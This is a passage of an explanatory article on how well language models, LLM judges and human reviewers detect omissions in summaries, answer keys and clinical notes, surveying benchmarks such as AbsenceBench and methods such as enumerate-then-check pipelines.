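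Chen and colleagues saw a similar drift in a system they ran for schools, in which language models wrote the answer keys for fill-in-the-blank questions and then reviewed their own drafts. From round to round, the keys contained fewer wrong answers but omitted more right ones. Under the equation alone, omissions would stay constant, so the increase suggests that the reviews were also removing correct answers. An automatic grader attributed 316 failures to omitted answers and 33 to wrong ones. But when it graded the same questions again, it repeated only 25% of its fail verdicts, and Chen and colleagues treat the figures as evidence of direction only.

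### What researchers have chosen to measure

Research on language models has also focused mostly on accuracy. Reiter's search of the ACL 2025 papers, which found no mention of omissions, was one of three counts he published in February 2026. At EMNLP 2025, another large language-technology conference, he found 64 papers on hallucination and one on omission. In a copy of the field's main paper archive from early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. Reiter concludes that the lack of interest is fairly recent, and he suspects that researchers prefer to study hallucinations partly because they are easier to detect. Some papers may discuss missing content using words such as "coverage" or "recall", which his search would have missed.

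FActScore, a standard measure introduced in 2023, splits a model's biography of someone into short facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. A biography that left out the subject's criminal conviction would lose no points for the omission. SAFE, another standard measure, followed in 2024 and added a stand-in for recall, which divides the number of supported facts by a target number K and caps the result at 1. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object in *Beyond Precision* that K comes from the typical output of a group of models, so it reflects how much models write and not what a reader needs. Any K correct facts earn full marks for recall. Amatya and colleagues found that choosing a different group of models could shift the combined score for identical answers by more than 0.1.

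Other measures, such as *LongRecall* (2025), compare the text with a reference list of facts. Jafari and colleagues build such a list automatically. Their software retrieves documents on the question and extracts facts from them, and a language model rates how relevant each fact is and how central it is to the topic. Covering an important fact then counts for more than covering a minor one.

The test covered six models, all small or fairly old by now, and first counted every fact equally. On one set of questions, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4% and a recall of 7.2%. On another set, though, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. As with any list of facts built by searching, a fact that the search missed does not count as an omission.

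Medicine has some of the clearest evidence that accuracy scores can hide serious omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the study Reiter cites, tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians first rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm that taking or omitting each one could do. The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 8.7%. Reiter's figure of 23% is therefore close to the worst model's rate and well above the best one's.

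Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. This is partly due to the design of the cases, since the figure would be 63.9% for a model that chose actions at random. Among harmful errors of every severity, only half were omissions. Wu and colleagues also warn that their strict automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. They still consider omissions especially dangerous because "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive."

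Their scores show that a model's rank can depend heavily on the measure used. Restraint is a form of precision that penalises recommendations of doubtful value. Completeness is the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission could cause at least moderate harm. OpenAI's o3 mini ranked first of the 31 models on restraint (69.3%) and last on completeness (28.2%).

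## How well reviewers notice missing items

Reviewers can notice omissions even though it is provably impossible to certify a report's completeness from the report alone. To measure how often they do, researchers usually remove something from a complete text and count how many reviewers notice.

### Missing lines, with the original alongside

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested about the easiest version of this task. Fu and colleagues gave a language model a document and a copy with roughly a tenth of the lines deleted, then asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for a current model. Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1 because recall alone would have given full marks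 to a model that copied out the entire original.

AbsenceBench, published in June 2025, tested whether 14 models could find what had been removed from a document when given both the original and the edited version. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best average score, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. Gemini's score varied with the material, from 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems to 30.9% on pull requests. A simple program that compares the two versions line by line would find every omission.

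The researchers also tested whether three of the models could find insertions, adding lines from the Harry Potter books about as often as they had deleted lines before. All three models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. When looking for deletions, the same models scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on pull requests. Part of this difference may come from the choice of inserted text, since a line from Harry Potter stands out in computer code even to someone who hasn't seen the original.

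Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which most current language models relate one part of a text to another. The model compares a "query" with a "key" for each token in its input and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line has no tokens in the shortened version and therefore no keys there to match.

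To test the attention explanation, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. The gains fit that explanation, but a marker also shows where each gap is, which would help any reader who tends to lose their place in a long comparison. Real reviewers don't have markers, because whoever inserted them would already have to know what was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) therefore tests models on clinical notes without markers or an answer key.

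When Fu and colleagues varied the share of deleted lines from none to half, the models did worse with fewer deletions. The researchers suspect that a long run of missing lines is easier to list, because the model can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that is still there. A nearly complete report is more likely to have scattered, single omissions, which random sampling is also least likely to find.

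### Newer models

These scores are now a year and a half old, although 2025 models still hold the top places on the leaderboard on the benchmark's website (*AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*). In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, using commercial contracts, pull requests and long sheets of school mathematics problems.

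Deletions were still harder to find than insertions, and Tong and colleagues describe performance on deletions as "far from ceiling". This time the inserted lines suited the documents, with invented clauses in contracts and invented code in pull requests. All three models still found insertions in pull requests almost perfectly, so out-of-place text cannot fully explain the difference. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on contracts but mostly did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

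Tong and colleagues mainly studied damaged text. They inserted spaces inside words, as poor scanning software does, and found that the three models were worst at spotting deletions when the damage was moderate. The models did somewhat better when a space separated every letter. The damage had less effect on how well they spotted insertions. A badly scanned contract is therefore a poor candidate for this kind of check, even if a person can still read it.

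Software can do the comparing instead. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a page of benchmark results, has a May 2026 entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older than the Claude model in the original test. As part of a pipeline that produces code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 44.7% on pull requests. The entry does not explain the low score.

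All these tests give the reviewer the original. A reader who has only the shortened text must notice that necessary information is missing. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) tests this with puzzles in which the solver works out a language's rules from a few examples. The researchers deleted one example that the solution depended on and told the models to decline if they had too little information, but the models almost never did.

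### Answer keys with two words missing

Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to an ordinary review, in which the reviewer sees a draft and may correct it. Each draft was an answer key listing the words that can express a given meaning. The correct answers came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The researchers prepared 240 keys in three versions: one complete, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words deleted. The wrong words were near misses, such as opposites or broader terms. A model then listed the words it would remove and those it would add, and got credit for a planted error only if it named the exact word.

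The reviewers were three models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The "B" in each model's name stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Deleted words restored | Words added to each complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

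The two smaller models caught wrong words about six or seven times as often as they restored deleted ones. The 72B model appears to close much of the gap, but it also added more than five words to keys that needed no additions.

If each model makes as many unnecessary additions to a damaged key as to a complete one, about 12% of the 72B model's additions are right. On average, it restores 0.75 words out of the two deleted and adds 5.46 others. The same rough calculation gives 20% for the 14B model and 15% for the 7B model. The largest model finds more of the missing words mainly because it proposes far more words. A few of the additions counted as wrong may be good answers, because WordNet leaves out some synonyms.

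How much the large number of suggestions matters depends on how they are handled. If software accepts them automatically, the answer key gets worse. But if a lawyer could find one missed clause by opening the eight documents a model suggested, most buyers would consider that time well spent.

### Why a raw detection rate misleads

Chen and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, and added 114 keys of another kind. For each of these, the reviewer saw a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", and the key was supposed to include every word that fitted the rule. The reviewer could find an omission by checking the list carefully, without relying on memory or vocabulary. GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the wrong entries and restored 63.6% of the missing ones.

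That detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the model does to a correct key. A reviewer could detect every omission by adding every unlisted word to every key. If five of the 15 words fit the rule and the key has only three of them, this reviewer adds the other 12, including the two that are missing. Its detection rate is 100%, but it hasn't identified which words were missing, and it would add words to a correct key just as readily.

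Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a false-alarm rate:

d = D − F.

D is the share of planted faults the reviewer detects. F is the share of complete keys on which the reviewer proposes the same kind of edit (a removal or an addition). The results for GPT-5.1 were as follows.

| Type of key and planted fault | D | F | d | 95% interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based list, wrong entries | 0.943 | 0.640 | +0.30 | +0.22 to +0.40 |
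| Rule-based list, missing entries | 0.636 | 0.544 | +0.09 | −0.01 to +0.20 |
| Synonyms, wrong entries | 0.858 | 0.654 | +0.20 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Synonyms, missing entries | 0.569 | 0.842 | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

GPT-5.1 catches wrong entries more often than its tendency to remove entries would explain. For missing entries on the rule-based lists, the interval around the corrected score includes zero, so the test does not clearly show that the model notices them. An earlier run on those lists gave corrected scores of +0.28 for wrong entries and +0.04 for missing ones. The exact figures vary between runs, but wrong entries scored higher in both.

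The −0.27 means that GPT-5.1 added words to complete synonym keys more often than it restored deleted words, not that it did worse than chance. F counts any addition, but D counts only the exact word that the researchers deleted. A random guess from the whole English vocabulary would almost never be that word, so subtracting F takes off too much. The same mismatch affects the figures for wrong entries, though probably less, because a key has only a handful of words to remove. GPT-5.1 is probably better at finding missing synonyms than d suggests. Even so, it tried to add something to more than half of the complete rule-based keys, where any addition would have been wrong.

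Chen and colleagues did not tell their reviewers how many entries a complete key should have or give them a checklist of categories. They acknowledge that such help might narrow the gap.

### Writing the rule instead of the list

The models could write almost perfect code for picking out the right words, so a failure to understand the rule does not explain why they left words out. On the rule-based lists, the Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters (3B) had an F1 score of 0.999 when it wrote code and 0.259 when it wrote the list itself. The 7B model scored 0.978 with code and 0.405 without, and the 14B model scored 0.999 and 0.475. All the programs ran without errors.

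Reasoning before answering has much the same effect. It raised GPT-5.1's score for listing words from 0.673 to 0.976, only 0.008 below its score for judging words one at a time. Claude Opus 4.8's listing score rose from 0.881 to 0.964, which was 0.035 below its judging score. Chen and colleagues think that reasoning lets a model apply the rule to each word in turn instead of producing the whole list at once. They report no test of whether reasoning also helps a model review someone else's list.

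A form with a box for every item gives some of the benefit of asking about each item separately. The 14B model scored 0.396 when it listed the words that fitted, 0.528 when it had to mark each of the 15 words, and 0.761 when the researchers asked about each word separately. This suggests a buyer would do better to ask an assistant about one document at a time than to ask for a list of every document with a problem.

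These remedies work less well when there is no simple rule to apply. Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests that should accept every correct computer program and reject faulty ones. A test that rejects correct programs has a kind of omission, since it leaves out valid answers. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on this task from 0.650 to 0.864 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

Asking the same model repeatedly did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had each model answer ten times, pooled the answers, and then had the model judge every entry. The pooled answers included at most 55% of the correct ones, and the filtered answers were not consistently better than a single attempt.

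Checking the tests against a known correct program was more useful. The Qwen models wrote program tests that rejected 58–81% of correct programs. When Chen and colleagues discarded every test that rejected one program known to be correct, only 20–39% of the tests remained, but these rejected about 5% or fewer of the other correct programs. The rejection rate was somewhat higher on programs written by other families of models. A buyer can try something similar by checking whether a due-diligence report mentions a troublesome contract the buyer already knows about. If the contract is missing, the search probably has wider problems. The buyer learns less from finding it there, because nothing suggests that due-diligence reports divide as neatly into good and bad as these tests did.

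### A reference list with gaps in it

Giving the reviewer a list to check against can backfire if the list is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had models check whether documents were current. The test included 24 faults that a model could find by comparing two texts. In one version the model saw only the texts, while in another it also received a record, presented as authoritative, from which the researchers had removed the relevant links.

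GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found 23 of the 24 faults from the texts alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 17. When also given the damaged record, GPT-5.5 and Claude each found nine, and Gemini found one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini reported no fault in the cases they missed, although they still had both texts. Scores fell similarly with a second random set of dropped links.

So recent models can be good at comparing two texts and still rely on a record that is wrong. A model that would otherwise have found the tenth loan agreement could miss it if given the finance director's list, which mistakenly includes only nine.

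### What people miss

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested people using a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The failure was a car that wouldn't start, and the main branches included a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems".

One group saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 such failures belonged under each branch. Another group did the same with some branches missing. If the first group put 40 failures under the branches the second group never saw, the second group should have added those 40 to "all other problems". In fact, people added far too few, and Fischhoff and his colleagues concluded that they were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". This was true of both college students and experienced garage mechanics.

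In the experiment, dividing one branch into two also made its causes seem more important. A report with three headings on employment disputes and none on loan agreements could have a similar effect.

Psychologists now call the underestimate "pruning bias". It is a case of omission neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to missing information. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

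In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test three of the competing explanations. People may find it hard to think of causes that the tree does not show (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and put it under one that is still there (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important (credibility). This last explanation seems especially likely with a polished report from a trusted adviser.

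In the fault-tree studies, researchers planted omissions but no errors, so the results do not show that people are worse at noticing omissions than errors. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) planted both. They asked 20 primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious faults. One misspelled the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies, one by overlooking signs of a possible blood clot and the other by attributing a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

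Five to seven of the 20 physicians (25% to 35%) dealt adequately with each fault, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. The ketoacidosis case was at the bottom of that range, with five physicians flagging it, but a difference of one or two people in a group of 20 means little. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Yet 90% of the group said the drafts were trustworthy, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

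Four faults are too few to establish that people notice errors and omissions equally well, and it is debatable whether telling a parent that a child has a stomach bug is an omission or a false statement. But the result conflicts with the pattern in Chen and colleagues' experiments, partly because the physicians did so badly on the errors. The 14B model caught 86% of the wrong words planted in its answer keys, whereas no more than 35% of the physicians corrected the misspelled medicine or the outdated advice. If busy people accept most of a draft without much scrutiny, they will miss both kinds of fault, so a draft that a person has reviewed may still contain false statements as well as omissions.

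Unlike the reviewers of the synonym keys, the physicians also had a short source to compare with each draft: the patient's message. The child's symptoms were in the message, so a physician could catch the omission by reading it and applying ordinary medical knowledge. To catch the outdated vaccination advice, the physician had to remember the current guidance, since nothing in the message would reveal the mistake. An omission can therefore be easier to find than an error when the reviewer has the source. But having the source does not guarantee that omissions will be found. The models in AbsenceBench also had the complete source, and none scored above 40% on pull requests.

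## Checking a summary against a source in hand

A checker who can read the whole source has the information needed to find every omission, which is not true of a literature search. The method that has worked best so far is enumerate-then-check, in which the checker first lists the facts in the source and then tests whether each one is in the summary. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with many closed questions that a checker can answer by looking for a passage.

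### Weighing facts by how many people include them

*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method for scoring summaries of news articles. Good summaries of the same articles differ, so the method uses reference summaries written by several people. An annotator splits these into content units, which are facts no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of reference summaries that contain it. For articles on the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, all four writers mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three of them dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3.

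If Dᵢ is the number of units of weight i in a new summary, its score is

P = (Σ i · Dᵢ) / Max,

where Max is the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose there are two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The best four-unit summary has both of the first kind and any two of the second, for a total of 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that no other writer included scores (4 + 6 + 0) / 14, or 0.71.

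Because Max depends on the summary's length, a summary containing only one fact would score a perfect 1 if that fact had the top weight. This mattered little in the study, where everyone wrote about 100 words, but it means the score alone does not measure recall. The list is more useful for finding omissions because it shows which heavily weighted facts a summary lacks.

Building a list of the points a summary should cover takes a lot of work. Nenkova and Passonneau found that they needed four or five human summaries before scores based on the list ranked other summaries reliably, and someone who already has that many good summaries has little need for an AI-written one. Newer methods have a language model draw up the list from the source.

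### How often AI scribes leave things out

Much of the recent work concerns AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note from a medical consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and got 565 notes. The consultations were role-played, simulated or written for the study, and none involved real patients. A language model checked each note twelve times for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each possible error that seemed important, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, the figure is 24.8%.

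Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. One clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice. Another note recorded a prescription but left out what the patient had said about allergies. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. They checked only errors that the software had proposed, so the notes may contain others it missed.

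### Notes with one fact removed

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same team then tested whether an LLM judge, a language model prompted to find faults in a text, would notice omissions of this kind. The test required notes that were known to be missing a particular fact. The team could not assume that the clinicians' notes in public datasets were complete to begin with, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the matching transcripts, in seven to eleven places on average.

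So the team worked from the transcripts. A model that saw only the transcript listed the facts a complete note should contain, and three further model calls criticised the list. The team used this list to repair the clinician's note, producing the clean version. Then they picked a fact, found every place where the note stated it, and deleted each one. A panel of models checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Removing a fact completely was difficult because nearly a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the check.

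The finished evaluation set contains 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an added or altered statement, each paired with a clean version of the same note. Some omissions are partial because the team deleted the main statement of a fact but left a fragment or a full restatement of it elsewhere in the note.

The test compared eight judges built on the same GPT-family model. They differed in whether the prompt asked about missing information as well as unsupported statements, whether the answer was yes/no or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the model answered once or eight times. The measure was how often a judge gave a flawed note a worse verdict than its clean version, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

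In practice, a checker has one note and no clean version to compare it with. The judge that had reached 0.63 flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be noise. The two yes/no judges that also checked for missing information flagged 40–42% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the clean ones.

### Asking more firmly

Across the eight designs, asking about completeness made the judges flag more notes of both kinds. This lowered their threshold for flagging a note but didn't make the flags more accurate. Asking for a score instead of a yes/no answer made them flag fewer of both kinds. Asking eight times helped only slightly.

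One change of wording worked better, in the prompt for a judge that the team already used commercially. The prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms. However, the false-alarm rate was already 12.1%, above the 10% that the team considers usable.

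They also tried GEPA, software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on notes held back for a final test. In all of these trials, the judge had to answer without reasoning first. An early GEPA run had produced a prompt telling the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, which it could not do without reasoning. When the team let it reason, this "evolved prompt" became one of the two methods that worked.

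### Following one allergy through the pipeline

The other method is a pipeline that splits the same procedure into several steps. One of the test notes was missing the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic.

First, a model reads the transcript without seeing the note and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation, including the clindamycin allergy. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported entries, then grades the remaining facts by importance. Under the team's written rubric, a missing drug allergy is "critical", the top grade. The judge then decides separately for each fact whether the note records it in full, in part or not at all. It finds no mention of the allergy, and the pipeline rechecks every fact the judge marked absent. Because a critical fact is still missing, the pipeline flags the note and gives the doctor the missing fact, its grade and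 the supporting words from the transcript.

The final rule, about critical facts, caught 20.6% of omissions in the held-back notes, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A more conventional score, which flags notes that cover too small a share of the facts, caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts. The coverage score does worse because one missing fact in 38 lowers it by less than three points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission 92.9%, so no cut-off separates them well.

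The team also gave a single-prompt judge the pipeline's list of facts but let it return one overall score. Having the list closed about a third of the gap between that judge and the pipeline. The rest of the gap closed when the judge had to give a verdict on every fact. Similarly, the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments did better when asked about each word separately.

On the full evaluation set the results were as follows.

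| Check | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Best hand-written omission prompt | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The evolved prompt catches more omissions than the pipeline and costs about a tenth as much, but it still misses more than 60% of the notes with an omission. Both methods do better on critical omissions, with the evolved prompt catching 58.9% and the pipeline 39.7%. The evolved prompt returns only a score, so a doctor who sees a 9 out of 10 has to reread the transcript to find out why.

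The pipeline's coverage score is also poor at finding false statements, because an invented finding does not remove any real one from the note. A hospital using the pipeline would need a separate check for errors. The evolved prompt does not have this weakness.

### Is the test circular?

The team made the test notes by listing facts from transcripts, and the pipeline finds omissions the same way, partly with the same models. The pipeline could be scoring well because it reproduces the team's list.

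*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* offers three pieces of evidence in reply. A cruder fact-listing method, which used different prompts and a different model to write the list, distinguished flawed notes from clean ones about as well as the pipeline did. The method that produced the lists recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best single-prompt judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict was whose, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

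The cruder recipe shows that the result is not a quirk of particular prompts or models. But it also takes its facts from the transcript, so it cannot show that those facts belong in a note, and a concise note may reasonably leave some out. The physician was the paper's lead author, and ten notes is a small sample. Nobody outside the team has yet judged whether omitting the deleted facts would be a real documentation failure. The team did the work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and designed the pipeline itself. It has released the test notes, prompts and judgements, so others can repeat the experiment.

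Notes from the three commercial scribes give better evidence, since nobody planted those omissions. Of the 87 notes in which the earlier study had verified an omission, the pipeline flagged 45. In about 34 of those, it identified the same missing fact, though this count is approximate because the team matched facts by their wording. But the false-alarm rates rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the evolved prompt, because real notes have small omissions throughout. After the team reset its threshold on these notes, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% of omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%.

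At those rates, a clean result is weak evidence that nothing was omitted. If 15.4% of notes have an omission, a note that passes the check still has about a 12% chance of having one. A flag is more informative because it raises the chance to roughly 53%.

### A fact that survives in the wrong place

In one test consultation, the note recorded an important examination finding twice, in the examination results and in the doctor's impression. The pipeline identified the missing finding when the team removed both statements, but none of the methods flagged the note when they removed only the one in the examination results, even though that section then made the results look normal.

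For 57 of the omissions, the omitted information was still stated in full elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of these and the evolved prompt caught four, about the rate at which it flags clean notes.

A checker that flags nothing here is arguably right, since the fact is still in the note. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs that the team built, the remaining statement was under a different heading, so a colleague who went straight to the examination results would be misled. A due-diligence report that mentions the bank's consent right under "Tax" but not under "Loan agreements" has the same fault. The team suggests checking each section separately against the facts that belong there, but has not tested this.

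### When a single prompt is enough

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the simplest of its three methods did best. Each method takes a question, source texts and an answer, and estimates what share of the sources' relevant facts the answer includes.

The most elaborate method splits the answer and the sources into single statements, discards the irrelevant ones and asks a model which statements imply which others. With 20 statements in the answer and 100 in the sources, that takes 13,900 comparisons, and the model judges each pair without its context. The second method generates questions from the texts, answers them from each text and compares the answers. The third gives a model all the material in one prompt and asks it to list the covered and missing facts. In a manual check of 50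 cases, the third method's output was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the second method and 48% for the first.

The conflict with the clinical results is smaller than it looks. The winning prompt asks for two lists of facts, so it is more like the evolved prompt than like a judge that gives one overall score. The manual check also used texts chosen because they contradicted each other, which makes an omission obvious when an answer gives only one side. On a second dataset with long source texts, the question-and-answer method did better with three of the five models tested. In a small sample of those cases, the single prompt sometimes failed to match a fact in the source with a paraphrase of it.

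The single prompt's accuracy also varied more with the choice of model. None of the methods checks whether a source is reliable, so an answer can lose marks for leaving out a false claim.

### Changing the source to see whether the summary depends on it

With a fact already chosen, a checker can test for it without asking a model's opinion. Karkehabadi and colleagues start with a source, a summary and one fact, such as that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. They change that fact in the source, for example to "two thirds", and leave the summary alone. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the source:

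Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source),

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If the summary says "nearly three quarters", it should become less probable when the source says "two thirds", which makes Δ large. If it says only "a large share", Δ should stay near zero. Averaging over several replacements makes the result steadier.

On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four models. The score is the chance that the method rates a summary without the fact as more likely to have an omission than a summary with it, so guessing would again score 0.5. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640, though several of the text-comparison methods were small models or rough adaptations of published systems.

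Much of the signal comes from wording. When the researchers also replaced facts with paraphrases, which should make no difference, and subtracted that effect, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" reversed the result. An automatic audit found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, although dropping those pairs barely changed the main scores. The method also needs a model whose token probabilities are available, and for now asking about the fact directly seems more practical.

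### Learning what doctors include

*OmitEHR* deals with the step that Karkehabadi and colleagues leave out, choosing which facts to check. It takes all the notes from a hospital stay, about 580 sentences on average, and an AI-written summary of the stay. To train the system, a language model labelled 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 past admissions according to whether the clinician's summary reflected each one, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels. For a new patient, the smaller model ranks the sentences, a language model checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100, and the system lists any that are not covered.

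Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 for a version in which a language model judged importance directly. A check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

These figures measure the precision of the warnings. Nobody read the full records to count the omissions that the system missed. There were probably many, because the top 100 sentences included only about 52% of the sentences labelled as belonging in a summary, though some of the others may repeat the same facts. The reviewers also saw no control items, such as facts that the summary did include, so there is no way to tell how readily they would have confirmed anything they were shown.

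### How long should the list be?

Each of these methods needs a list of facts, made by a person or a model, and the length of the list affects the result. For consultations where people had listed 24 essential facts on average, the model behind the clinical test notes listed 42. The cruder recipe listed about 62 and flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because no normal note contains that many facts. But the shorter lists made by people missed 13 important facts that the model found, across 7 of 30 consultations.

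Poor source material makes the list less reliable. With the team's first prompt, 19 of 57 lists made from real recordings had serious faults that one round of revision did not fix, partly because the model had stated garbled speech as fact. The team reduced that number to four by correcting the prompt and its input and adding a rule for deleting disputed items.

When a source is long, someone has to decide which facts matter. If each of the 12,000 documents in the buyer's data room yielded 38 facts, the list would have 456,000 entries. A checker could ask about every one, but most would be trivial.

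### Who decides what is important?

Models do not agree on this by themselves. The team behind the clinical tests had two models, successive generations of one family, grade the importance of the same 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral. They agreed on 66%, but they would have agreed on many by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ is about 59%, so κ is only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

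With a written rubric that defined each grade and gave examples, agreement between two models from different families reached 0.66. The rubric may not explain all of the improvement, because the second test also used different models and more items. In a comparison closer to the original, agreement was still between 0.50 and 0.56.

Agreement on the grades does not make them right. The physician on the team regraded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline and considered all ten medically relevant, but called only one critical at first and six after a second look with more context. The choice of grade strongly affects which notes are flagged. If the pipeline also flagged notes for missing "supporting" facts, it would catch 59.0% of omissions but flag 35.7% of clean notes.

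People also disagree about what counts as an omission. At least one of two clinicians confirmed 141 of the candidate omissions from *OmitEHR*, but both confirmed only 71. Consulting a few more people may not resolve the disagreement. In the Pyramid study, one summary scored 0.76 against three other people's summaries but 0.52 against nine, because most writers included facts that had carried little weight among the three.

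The standard for importance affects how common omissions appear to be. Fox and colleagues took about a fifth of their notes and had the same model review the same candidate errors under a strict instruction and a lenient one. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of those notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Human audits of AI scribes have found that omissions make up between 54% and 86% of all errors, and differences in standards could account for a spread of that size.

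A buyer who wants this kind of check on a due-diligence report therefore has to write a rubric for the deal, with examples of what counts as critical. The medical rubric would not help, and a model given no rubric might apply a different standard after its next update.

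## Estimating how much a literature search missed

Systematic reviewers and lawyers who search large document collections estimate what they missed by using documents they already knew about, the overlap between two searches, or a sample of the documents they discarded. They have to estimate because they don't know how many relevant documents exist, whereas a checker with a whole consultation transcript can list its facts and look for each one in the note.

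### Searching for studies already known to belong

In a known-item test, a team collects studies that certainly belong in the review, runs its search, and counts how many of them the search finds. The result is called relative recall:

relative recall = known studies found / known studies that the database holds.

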